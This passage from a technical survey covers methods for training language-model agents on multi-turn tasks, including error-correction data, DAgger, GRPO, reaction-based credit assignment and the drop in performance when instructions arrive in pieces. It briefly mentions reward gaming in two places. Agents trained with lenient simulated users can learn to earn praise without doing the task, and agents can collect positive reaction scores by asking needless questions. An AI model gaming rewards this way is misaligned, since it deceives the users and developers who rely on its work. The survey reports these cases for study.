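*AgentRefine* addresses this by showing the model mistakes and how to recover from them. GPT-4o starts with a short description of a person and invents an environment, a task and a list of allowed actions. It then plays both game master and player, as in a tabletop role-playing game. The player sometimes takes a wrong action, the game master reports that it didn't work, and the player tries something else. Fu and colleagues require at least two such corrections per trajectory. As in GLM-5's training, the loss excludes the faulty steps.

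AgentRefine solved more tasks than Agent-FLAN in four environments that neither model had trained on. Its success rate was 37.5% against 25.0% on BabyAI, where a simulated robot moves through rooms, and 14.4% against 1.1% on science experiments. It also led on planning games and text adventures. Weighted by the number of tasks in each environment, AgentRefine solved about 24%, only slightly more than the ordinary Llama 3 chat model's 23%, while Agent-FLAN solved 12%. Fu and colleagues attribute the chat model's strength to Meta's extensive alignment data and additional reinforcement learning. Their own training started from the base version of Llama 3, which had neither.

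A smaller experiment with 8,000 trajectories isolates the corrections. The next table shows success rates in percent.

| Training data | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Science experiments | Planning games | Text adventures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes masked, corrections trained on | 48.5 | 37.1 | 7.7 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| No mistakes or corrections | 49.3 | 30.4 | 5.5 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| Mistakes trained on as well | 29.9 | 23.2 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 5.0 |

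The corrections helped in four of the five environments, although the text adventures have only 20 tasks, so each success there counts for 5%. Training the model to write both the mistakes and the corrections hurt performance more than leaving both out.

AgentRefine's robustness to changed commands probably comes from the range of invented environments in its training data, each with its own list of actions, which forces a model to read the instructions. The corrections do not explain it. When Fu and colleagues repeated the wording test with the 8,000-trajectory models, the version trained without mistakes or corrections averaged 48.8% and the version trained with them averaged 48.5%. A model trained on half as much data averaged 31.0%. AgentRefine had also never trained on ALFWorld's original commands, so it had not learned habits that the new wording could disrupt.

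### Single-turn against multi-turn data

These studies compare training on trajectories with no such training, or compare one collection of trajectories with another. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked whether multi-turn examples teach more than the same number of single-turn ones. They built a single-turn set and a multi-turn set, each with about 700 examples, from two public collections of tool-use data, xLAM and ToolACE. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set for 20 passes with identical settings, then tested both on BFCL. The scores are percentages.

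| Training data | Multi-turn items | Single-turn items, synthetic | Single-turn items from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.7 | 88.5 | 79.3 |
| Single-turn | 20.2 | 89.5 | 79.9 |
| Multi-turn | 15.9 | 88.6 | 80.7 |

Training on the multi-turn data lowered the model's score on multi-turn tasks by 6.8 points. Training on the single-turn data lowered that score by 2.5 points and helped slightly on single requests.

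Liu and colleagues trained both models with RL, as the paper's appendix explains, so this result is not a failure of imitation learning. In training, the model reads a recorded conversation up to some point and writes several versions of the next reply. Each version earns a reward of 1 if its tool calls match the recorded ones exactly, and 0 otherwise. Everything before that reply comes from the recording, so the model never has to continue from its own earlier replies.

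The single-turn and multi-turn training also differed in filtering and reward. Liu and colleagues removed single-turn examples that the starting model got right in all eight attempts, but left the multi-turn examples unfiltered. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt earns the same reward, because no attempt differs from the group's average. The multi-turn set therefore probably held fewer useful examples. The single-turn reward also required the model to put its reasoning and tool calls inside the proper tags, while the multi-turn reward had no format requirement.

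Each result comes from a single training run. Liu and colleagues tested the models more than once, but repeated tests don't show how much results vary between training runs. They also found that changing only the random seed can shift BFCL's multi-turn scores by about three points, so the drop after single-turn training could be chance. The drop after multi-turn training is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from one small model and 700 examples.

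Liu and colleagues suspect the training data is at fault, because errors and ambiguities build up over a recorded conversation, and a call that counts as correct early on may be a poor choice that causes trouble later. Neither training set had much in common with the test. They converted sentences into vectors and measured an average similarity of 0.063 between the multi-turn training data and BFCL's conversations, compared with 0.132 among BFCL's conversations.

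They then built a better multi-turn set from another collection of 23,000 examples. They kept conversations of two to six turns and discarded examples that a stronger model failed in all eight attempts or that called for more than one tool at once. About 2,600 remained, with a similarity to BFCL of 0.082. The model trained on them scored 39.4% on the multi-turn items. But the untrained model scored 37.2% with better instructions alone, so the training seems to have added only about two points.

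The gain was clearer on ACEBench, a separate test of tool use, but only after Liu and colleagues revised the training set. The model trained on the original 2,600 examples scored 66.0%, barely above the starting model's 65.4%. After they enlarged the set to about 6,000 examples and shortened the longest prompts, a newly trained model scored 77.5%, and the score on ACEBench's ordinary multi-turn items rose from 64.7% to 79.5%. They did not train a model on a single-turn set of the same size and quality for comparison, so the results show that curated conversations can help, but not that the multi-turn format is the reason.

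### Covariate shift

Even carefully filtered recordings of an expert don't show an agent how to recover from mistakes the expert never made. Suppose an airline agent learns from an expert who always reads the flight list correctly. If the agent later books a connecting flight by mistake and the customer complains, it has no example of how to respond, and it may apologise and book the same flight again. This mismatch between the situations in the training examples and those the agent gets itself into is called covariate shift.

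Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that under imitation the damage can grow with the square of a task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where π is the trained agent, π* is the expert, and T is the number of steps. J is the expected total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is how often the trained agent departs from the expert's choice, measured in situations that the expert gets into.

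The square comes from adding up the steps that a first mistake could spoil. At any step, the agent makes its first mistake with a probability of about ε. In the worst case, that mistake spoils that step and every later one. A first mistake at step one spoils T steps, one at step two spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is then about ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which equals εT(T + 1)/2.

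This table shows the expected number of bad steps for an agent that errs 1% of the time. The last column uses the exact calculation, not the approximation above.

| Length of task | Each mistake spoils only its own step | Agent never recovers from its first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 steps | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 steps | 0.4 | 7.2 |

Doubling the length of a task doubles the number of bad steps if the agent recovers at once, and almost quadruples it if the agent never recovers. The chance of a flawless run is the same in both columns because it depends only on avoiding a first mistake.

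More recordings of the same kind lower ε by helping the agent copy the expert more accurately, but they still don't show it what to do after its own mistakes. If a task becomes twice as long, the developer has to cut ε to a quarter of its value to keep the same bound. Ross and colleagues' solution was to let the agent act and have the expert supply the right action in the situations the agent reached.

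*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that the bound describes the worst case. In many tasks, agents can recover from mistakes more easily. For example, an agent that opens the wrong file can usually close it and open another.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the classical analysis is also too pessimistic about imitation. They study training with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. If the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and a task's total reward stays within a fixed range, the number of recordings needed for a given level of performance does not have to grow with the task's length. Most agent tasks meet the reward condition because they end in a single success or failure. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the imitator and the expert did not widen as the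 tasks got longer.

The result assumes that the model can match its teacher, which is doubtful when a model with a few billion parameters imitates GPT-4 or Claude, and that the teacher's behaviour does not become much harder to learn as tasks get longer. Even so, it shows that imitation need not fail on long tasks. With enough recordings and a capable enough model, first mistakes become so rare that the lack of recovery examples matters little.

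Language-model agents can also drift because they read their own earlier messages and reasoning at every step. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, looked for drift in agents that fix software bugs, a task that can take up to 80 steps. The student models were Qwen models fine-tuned to imitate thousands of trajectories from a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers converted trajectories into vectors to compare students with experts, and found that the differences grew as the trajectories went on, despite the imitation training. In one example, a student spent its first 29 steps looking for the bug without finding it.

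### Poor data or the wrong method?

The disappointing results have two possible explanations. Either the trajectories were poor, or imitating recordings is the wrong way to train an agent.

Covariate shift is a weak explanation for the drop that Liu and colleagues observed, although their RL is subject to it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove that RL on fixed, recorded histories has the same kind of quadratic bound as imitation. In their example, a maths tutor makes a small logical error. A real student would object or get confused, but the tutor has practised only on histories of flawless lessons. Such a bound limits how far an agent can fall behind the one that produced its data, but it doesn't explain why Qwen3-4B did worse after training than before. The model must have learned bad habits, or behaviour that BFCL penalises, from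 something in the examples or the reward.

Other results also suggest that the data matters. AutoInteract, which also used RL on fixed conversation histories, and APIGen-MT, which used SFT on verified trajectories, produced large gains on multi-turn tests. In *AgentTuning*, filtering the training trajectories raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 1.34 to 1.96 on seen tasks and from 0.47 to 0.65 on unseen ones. Training on recorded interactions can evidently work well when someone has checked the recordings and the new tasks resemble the training tasks.

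The method matters more once the data are reasonably good. *AgentBank*'s gains levelled off as the number of trajectories grew. This may be because further recordings mostly repeat situations the model already handles, but it may also have other causes, such as the limits of a small model. Training on *AgentRefine*'s corrections improved results in unseen environments, but GPT-4o invented the mistakes being corrected, and the model being trained will make different ones.

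Lauffer and colleagues make the most direct comparison. They applied the same filter to all their trajectories, keeping only those that passed the software's tests and contained no long repetitive loops. Training on attempts that the student began and the stronger model took over improved success by 13% to 14% relative to training on complete recordings of the stronger model.

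## What changes when the model learns from its own interactions?

A model that trains on its own attempts encounters its own mistakes, which recordings of an expert don't contain. It needs feedback on those attempts, either from a stronger model that writes the right action at each step or from a program that checks the final result. Both approaches have outperformed imitating expert recordings in controlled comparisons, but learning from final results works poorly when the model almost never succeeds at the start.

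### Expert corrections at every step

The remedy for covariate shift that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed goes by the name DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* applies it to agents that fix software bugs. The model in training is the student, and a stronger model is the teacher. Each round has four stages:

1. The student and the teacher work on a task together. At every step, a random draw decides which of them acts.
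2. Whichever of them acts, the teacher writes the action it would take at that point.
3. The developers fine-tune the student on the teacher's actions, each paired with the history that led up to it.
4. They lower the teacher's share of the steps for the next round, so the student gradually takes over.

Suppose the student is an airline agent that offers a connecting flight, and the customer objects. The teacher writes a good reply to the objection, and the student trains on that reply. The student reads its own mistake as part of the history but doesn't learn to repeat it. Without the teacher's early help, a weak student would often get stuck, and the teacher would have little chance to demonstrate the later stages of a task.

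In a simpler variant, the student acts alone up to some step and the teacher then finishes the task, much as in the experiment by Lauffer and colleagues. The table compares both versions with other training methods on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports. It shows the percentage of 466 tasks that each of two Qwen3 models solved.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
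|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| DAgger, teacher finishes the task | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger, student and teacher alternate at random | 27.3 | 29.8 |

In on-policy distillation, the student makes every attempt alone, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. This requires the teacher's probabilities, which rules out closed models such as GPT and Gemini as teachers, whereas DAgger needs only the teacher's text. GRPO trained on 293 tasks and the other methods on 2,338, so comparing its result with theirs is not fair.

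The study also measured the gap between the smaller student's token probabilities and the teacher's in situations the student had reached. With SFT, the gap first fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, the gap stayed near 0.10. Covariate shift predicts this pattern, since SFT kept improving the imitation only in situations the teacher had reached.

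SFT taught the smaller model, in large part, to finish its tasks. The model submitted a solution for 52% of tasks before SFT and 98% after. DAgger left that rate unchanged, so its further gain came from submitting more correct solutions. But DAgger requires the teacher to respond at every step of every attempt. It also trains the student to copy the teacher, so a developer who wants to train the best available model has no obvious teacher to use.

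### Learning from the final result

RL needs only tasks whose results a program can check, not a teacher. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration at Apple in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model in AppWorld, a set of nine simulated consumer apps, including ones for payments, email and shopping. The reward was the share of a task's tests that the agent passed. After training on only 24 scenarios, the agent outperformed OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, by 9 percentage points.

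The agent's behaviour also changed, although nobody had written examples of the new behaviour for it to copy. It looked up its tools' documentation about 60% more often and gave up after a failed call only about a third as often. It also used words such as "assuming" about 30 times less often in its reasoning.

GRPO turns the rewards of a group of attempts into training signals. The signal for attempt k, its advantage, is

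Aₖ = (Rₖ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where Rₖ is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the attempt's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Dividing by σ gives rare results more weight. A single success among eight attempts has an advantage of about 2.6, but when seven of the eight succeed, each success gets only about 0.4. Chen and colleagues use a related method that leaves out this division, because they found that their agent learned better without it.

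When the attempt is a whole conversation, every token the agent wrote receives the same advantage. Suppose an airline agent sensibly asks a customer what time she would like to fly, but then books the wrong day. The reward is 0, so training makes both the question and the booking error less likely. If the agent instead misreads the request, corrects itself and succeeds, training reinforces the misreading along with the correction.

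Over many attempts these errors partly cancel out, because conversations that include the good question succeed more often than those without it. The final reward is therefore a noisy measure of each action's value, and it gets noisier as more actions share it. Credit assignment means working out which parts of an attempt caused its success or failure. The model still learns nothing from a group of attempts that all have the same outcome.

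### Using the customer's next message

A user's reply often contains a clue about what the agent has just done. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) use this clue for credit assignment in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*. Their method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), divides a conversation into segments, each covering everything the agent does between two user messages, including its tool calls.

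A language model plays the customer. With each message, it also labels the customer's reaction, but the agent never sees the label. FACA converts each label into a score for the segment just before it.

| Customer's reaction | Score |
|---|---|
| Agrees to a proposal, gives information the agent asked for, or ends the conversation satisfied | +1 |
| Stays vague, or the label is unreadable | 0 |
| Asks for an explanation, challenges a proposal, or changes her mind | −1 |

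The program compares each score with the scores of other attempts at the same task and the same point in the conversation. It calculates a reaction advantage with the GRPO formula, using these scores instead of final rewards. The complete advantage for a segment is then

A = outcome advantage + 0.5 × reaction advantage

Zhao and colleagues chose the factor of 0.5 to keep the verified outcome dominant. FACA needs no extra attempts and no separate model to judge the segments.

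In this invented example, an agent attempts the same task four times. The customer wants a non-stop flight on Saturday morning. The agent makes the booking after the two segments in the table.

| Attempt | First segment | Score | Second segment | Score | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what time she wants to fly | +1 | Offers the morning non-stop | +1 | Right |
| 2 | Asks what time she wants to fly | +1 | Offers a connecting flight | −1 | Wrong |
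| 3 | Offers a connecting flight | −1 | Apologises and offers the morning non-stop | +1 | Right |
| 4 | Quotes fare codes she doesn't understand | −1 | Offers a connecting flight | −1 | Wrong |

Two of the four attempts succeed, so the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The outcome advantage is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The reaction scores in each segment have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each reaction advantage equals its score and adds or subtracts 0.5.

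| Attempt | Outcome only, both segments | FACA, first segment | FACA, second segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

With FACA, the good question in attempt 2 has a higher advantage than the bad offer that followed it, and the correction in attempt 3 has a higher advantage than the mistake. But the good question's advantage is still negative and the mistake's is still positive, so in this group FACA reduces the misplaced credit without removing it.

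If all four bookings had been wrong, the outcome part would be zero, and the question about flight times would get +0.5 and the fare codes −0.5. In Zhao and colleagues' training runs, all attempts had the same outcome in 39% of groups for the smaller model and 31% for the larger one. In those groups, training rewards only the simulated customer's reactions.

### What FACA gained, and where

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 1,580 recorded conversations. They then trained some copies with outcome-only GRPO and others with FACA. Both methods used the same simulated customer and airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. They trained three copies of each model per method and averaged the results.

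The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt. The average covers nine tests: airline and retail in all three versions of τ-bench, telecom in the second and third, and banking in the third.

| Model and training | Nine-test average | Telecom, τ² | Telecom, τ³ | Banking, τ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2 | 4.4 | 21.1 | 3.1 |
| + SFT | 22.7 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| + SFT, then outcome-only RL | 34.7 | 30.7 | 29.8 | 3.4 |
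| + SFT, then FACA | 40.6 | 41.2 | 53.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.6 | 2.6 | 23.7 | 3.1 |
| + SFT | 25.4 | 1.8 | 16.7 | 4.1 |
| + SFT, then outcome-only RL | 42.5 | 26.3 | 50.6 | 3.8 |
| + SFT, then FACA | 52.7 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 7.2 |

The largest gain came from outcome-only RL, which added 12 points to the smaller model's average and 17 to the larger one's. Fine-tuning on recordings barely changed either average. Six of the nine tests use the two domains in which the agents practised, so some improvement on those was to be expected. But telecom scores also rose, most of all in τ²-bench, even though the RL training included no telecom tasks.

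FACA raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average by another 5.9 points and the 14-billion model's by another 10.2. At both sizes, each of its three runs beat the matching outcome-only run. Telecom accounts for about two thirds of the additional gain in the smaller model and almost all of it in the larger one. Without the two telecom tests, the average gains would be about 2.7 and 0.4 points. FACA also did worse than outcome-only RL on one retail test with the smaller model and on two with the larger.

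Telecom differs from the other domains because the customer operates the phone. If the agent tells her to switch the network mode, she can say in her next message whether it worked. An airline customer can't see whether the agent has changed the right record in a database, so her reaction is weaker evidence of whether it did. Zhao and colleagues propose that FACA helps when the user can observe the effects of the agent's actions, and that the length of the conversation matters less. The near-zero banking scores fit this explanation, since those tasks depend on finding rules in a large set of documents, and the customer's reactions help little with that.

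They also checked whether the content of the reactions mattered, using one 8-billion-parameter training run per condition.

| Reaction scores used in training | Nine-test average | Telecom average |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | 34.7 | 30.3 |
| Correct | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| Attached to the wrong segment, one place off | 33.9 | 29.4 |
| Random | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Reversed | 15.1 | 17.1 |

Random or misplaced scores removed the whole gain, so giving different parts of a conversation different credit is not enough to produce it. One run per condition is weak evidence, but the gap here is much wider than the half-point spread among the three outcome-only runs at this size.

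Some of the telecom improvement came from the FACA agent staying within the test's error limit. In one pair of 14-billion-parameter runs on the τ² telecom tasks, the FACA agent solved 73 tasks that the outcome-only agent failed. In 68 of them, the outcome-only agent had exceeded the limit. Zhao and colleagues print one such task in full, in which both agents tried to use phone tools that only the customer has. The FACA agent did this twice, while the outcome-only agent did it five times, which ended its attempt.

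Scoring reactions also has weaknesses. A customer who challenges an airline agent for correctly refusing a forbidden change lowers the credit for that refusal, and an agent can collect positive scores by asking for information it doesn't need. Real customers don't label their reactions, so training on real conversations would require inferring the labels from the messages. The results show a higher success rate, but each trained model attempted each task only once, so they don't show whether the agents became more consistent when repeating a task.

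### What does reinforcement learning improve?

A higher success rate could mean that the agent chooses better at every step, or that it copes better when something goes wrong. In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) observed in simple games that agents can choose well at most steps and still fail long tasks.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3-4B model before and after GRPO training. They put both versions in identical situations, with the same history, sampled 16 actions from each, and compared the average quality. They used two tasks in which the quality of an action can be measured exactly. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid with holes in it, and a program can calculate the value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent writes a program, sees the test results and revises it, so the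 quality of each revision can be measured by the share of tests it passes.

The trained version chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% in FrozenLake. During training, success on whole DeepCoder-MT tasks rose while the average quality of single actions fell.

The result reversed when Zhu and colleagues inserted a mistake just before the comparison. In FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they used a smaller model to damage the program so that it failed more tests. The trained version now chose the better action 65.7% of the time in FrozenLake and 67.3% in DeepCoder-MT. When both versions continued from the same mistake to the end of the task, the trained one succeeded in 51.3% of FrozenLake attempts, compared with 38.6% for the untrained one. In DeepCoder-MT, the rates were 38.5% and 22.9%.

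On BFCL, where the mistakes came from real attempts, the trained model corrected a failed tool call on its next try 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% before training. This is direct evidence that RL teaches models to recover from mistakes, which recordings of experts leave out. It also explains why the gain is hard to see in tests that score one action at a time.

The trained model solved more tasks than the untrained one even when each had as many as 128 attempts, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that RL extends what the model can do. Yet the untrained model gave quite ordinary probabilities to most of the trained model's individual actions. Both findings can hold because probabilities multiply across steps, so a long sequence can be very unlikely even if every step in it is plausible.

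### Training with different step limits

An agent that relies on recovering from mistakes needs extra steps to do so. Zhu and colleagues tested this by limiting the number of steps, which they call turns. The maximum was 70 steps in FrozenLake, 24 in BFCL and 10 in the other two tests. With only a quarter of those steps, the model trained with standard RL did no better than the untrained model, and it did slightly worse on three of the four tests.

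The paper's remedy, BudgetMix RL, varies the step limit during training and leaves the rest of the RL method unchanged. For each task, the program randomly picks one of ten limits between 10% and 100% of the maximum and uses it for every attempt in the group. The agent's instructions include the limit and the number of steps left. An attempt that runs out of steps gets a reward of 0, so under a tight limit the agent earns a reward only if it succeeds early.

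The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B with GRPO. Each figure is pass@8, the percentage of tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Test | Quarter of the steps: untrained | Standard RL | BudgetMix | All steps: untrained | Standard RL | BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
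| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

BudgetMix beat standard RL by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the steps, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three quarters, across two model sizes, three RL methods and all four tests. With all the steps, it led by about one point. It also stopped the decline in the quality of individual actions.

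Because these are pass@8 scores, they don't show whether BudgetMix makes an agent more consistent. The decline in single-action performance under standard RL is especially concerning when a mistake can't be undone. An agent that has learned to fix a faulty program by running it again can't take back a payment the same way.

Better credit assignment can also help with tight limits, but only where the value of each step can be measured. In FrozenLake, rewarding each move by its exact value preserved the agent's advantage at every limit. In BFCL, where no exact measure exists, two methods that estimate credit for each step did about as well as plain GRPO.

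*AgentGym-RL*, a framework for training agents in several simulated environments, starts with a short limit on rounds and raises it in stages. In its search tasks, training with a limit of ten rounds from the start often collapsed, and the agent repeated itself. A limit of five was stable but kept the agent from learning to search more deeply. Raising the limit in stages gave higher rewards in the end. BudgetMix has a different purpose, which is to keep the agent effective under short limits, so it keeps drawing them until training ends.

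### When the simulated user is unrealistic

Practising on its own conversations exposes an agent to its own mistakes, but the replies still come from a simulated user. Wang and colleagues, whose bound for training on fixed histories appeared above, prove a matching one for this problem:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R × Σ (H − i) δᵢ

J_real and J_sim are the agent's expected total rewards with real and simulated users. H is the number of turns, R is the largest reward per turn, and δᵢ measures how much the simulated user's replies at turn i differ from a real user's. The sum runs from turn 0 to turn H − 1. As with the earlier bound, early differences matter most, and the sum can grow with the square of the number of turns.

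Language models that are only prompted to play users tend to accept wrong answers or give away the right one, so an agent trained with them can learn to earn praise without doing the task. To reduce this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the simulated user on example conversations before starting RL, and called the combination Calibrated Interactive RL. They tested it with a small model, Gemma-3-4B, in conversations about maths problems and document editing. They scored the edited documents with BLEU, which measures how much a text's wording overlaps with that of a reference text.

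| Training | Maths, % correct | Editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| RL on fixed conversation histories | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| RL with a prompted simulated user | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| RL with a fine-tuned simulated user | 91.5 | 34.6 |

In editing, training with the prompted simulated user left the agent worse than no training, but fine-tuning that user reversed the damage. In maths, where a program checks the final answer, training with either simulated user helped, and the difference between the two was small compared with the variation between runs.

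However, the example conversations came from a larger language model playing the user, not from people. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of simulated user can determine whether training succeeds, but it doesn't measure how closely the fine-tuned simulated user resembles a real person. *MIMESIS* (2026) instead trains its simulated user on human conversations, with added feedback from simulation tasks, then freezes it and has the agent practise with it.

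### What the model has to know beforehand

RL can reinforce only what the model does at least occasionally. It is hard to study how much the results depend on the starting model, because developers seldom know everything in a language model's original training data. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* by training small models from scratch on an invented crafting game. The agent combines ingredients into intermediate products and then into a target item, using recipes it must learn from its training data. Short tasks take up to 5 steps, medium ones 6 to 8, and long ones 9 or more.

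They trained three starting models, one on good plans only and two on mixtures of good and poor plans. In the poor plans, the agent picks ingredients without working out what it needs. They then applied either GRPO, with a reward for the final result, or on-policy distillation from an ideal teacher. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over short, middle and long tasks.

| Plans in the original training data | Before | GRPO on short tasks | GRPO on long tasks | Distillation on long tasks |
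|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good only | 79.3 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 78.2 |
| Half good, half poor | 26.1 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| One third good, two thirds poor | 15.2 | 22.6 | 13.6 | 33.8 |

When the initial training data contained only good plans, further training did not help. When it contained an even mixture of good and poor plans, GRPO helped a good deal, since the model could already plan both ways and the rewards favoured the way that worked. When most of the plans were poor, GRPO failed on long tasks because nearly every attempt failed, leaving no contrast within a group to learn from. Distillation still worked because the teacher gives feedback on every token, even in a failed attempt.

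This may partly explain why GRPO did so little for the bug-fixing agents in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, which solved only about a tenth of their tasks before training. It also suggests using imitation or a teacher until the model succeeds some of the time, then switching to RL. Distillation has a limit too. Men and colleagues found that when the teacher had different recipes from the student for the same items, the student lost some of its existing skill without properly learning the new recipes.

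They disagree with Zhu and colleagues' reading of repeated attempts. In their view, a model that fails a long task every time may still have the knowledge it needs, because the right sequence can be too rare to turn up even in many attempts. RL would then make an existing ability usable without creating a new one. Under both accounts, the agent gains the practical ability to complete a long sequence.

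Men and colleagues also varied the length of the tasks in the original training data. A model trained only on short tasks solved 93% of short tasks when it had eight attempts, but under 1% of middle-length tasks and no long ones. Adding 5% of the available middle-length examples raised success on middle-length tasks to 52%. With all the short and middle-length examples already included, adding 5% of the long ones raised success on long tasks only from 2.7% to 11.5%, while adding half of them raised it to 78.5%.

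These models were trained only on the crafting game. The RL methods meant to extend single-turn skill to longer conversations start from general language models, which may more easily combine what they have learned from short tasks.

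## Why do models do worse when a task arrives in pieces, and can training repair it?

A model that solves a problem stated in one message often fails when the user states the same problem over several messages. Since the model has the knowledge it needs, this failure is a promising target for training, and methods published in 2026 repair much of it in small models.

### One instruction cut into pieces

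The standard measurement comes from *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025). The researchers took instructions from existing tests for six tasks, 90 to 120 per task. They used a language model to split each instruction into pieces and reviewed every result by hand. A user reveals the resulting "sharded instruction" one piece at a time.

In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user then adds one fact per message, first that the fight is with his sister, then that he makes 20 an hour, then that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The problem already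 looks complete before the last message, when the answer appears to be 3 hours.

A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user. It reveals at most one piece per message, choosing the one that best fits the conversation so far. The model being tested isn't told that more information will follow. A program scores each complete answer it gives, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. Only the best answer counts, so the model may get several tries in a conversation but only one when it receives the whole task at once.

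Splitting an instruction might lose information, so Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces as a list in one message. They tested 15 models ten times on each instruction in each format, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The table averages their published scores across the models. The first four tasks are scored pass or fail, and the last two are graded from 0 to 100.

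| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Tool calls | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Grade-school maths | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captions for tables | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries of documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

When models received the pieces together in a list, they kept about 95% of their original score on average, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Splitting a task across several messages isn't enough to cause the drop either, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when they got the whole text. Each new message in translation only adds to the answer, whereas in the other tasks it can change the whole answer.

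### How large is the drop?

Laban and colleagues report an average drop of 39%, but they also write that performance fell from 90% to 65%. These figures don't agree. The 39% is a relative loss, while the fall from 90% to 65% is 25 percentage points, or a relative loss of 28%.

The 39% comes from dividing each model's score when it receives one piece per message by its score on the original instruction. Averaged over tasks and models, this ratio is 0.61. The figures of 90 and 65 don't match the paper's detailed results. Even the four pass/fail tasks, which have the highest scores, average 84 with the original instruction and 49 in pieces, a relative loss of about 41%. The 39% is therefore the better figure. It means a model that solves 90 of 100 tasks from a single message would solve about 55 in conversation.

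### Good runs and bad runs

Laban and colleagues use the ten runs per instruction to calculate the model's aptitude and unreliability on each instruction, then average each measure across instructions. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is close to the model's best result. Unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

They illustrate the difference with ten invented instructions, each attempted ten times. The first row shows the single-message result, and the other two show different ways the average could fall to 60.

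| Results | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine instructions always solved, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Six always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Nine solved in six or seven runs out of ten, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The real results are closer to the last row. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, aptitude fell from 83 to 71 and unreliability rose from 13 to 50.

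Unreliability is a coarse measure on pass/fail tasks because an instruction solved in three runs out of ten scores 100, the same as one solved in seven. The average therefore mostly reflects how many instructions have mixed results. Its rise shows that models can still solve most of these tasks some of the time, so pass@k falls much less than pass^k.

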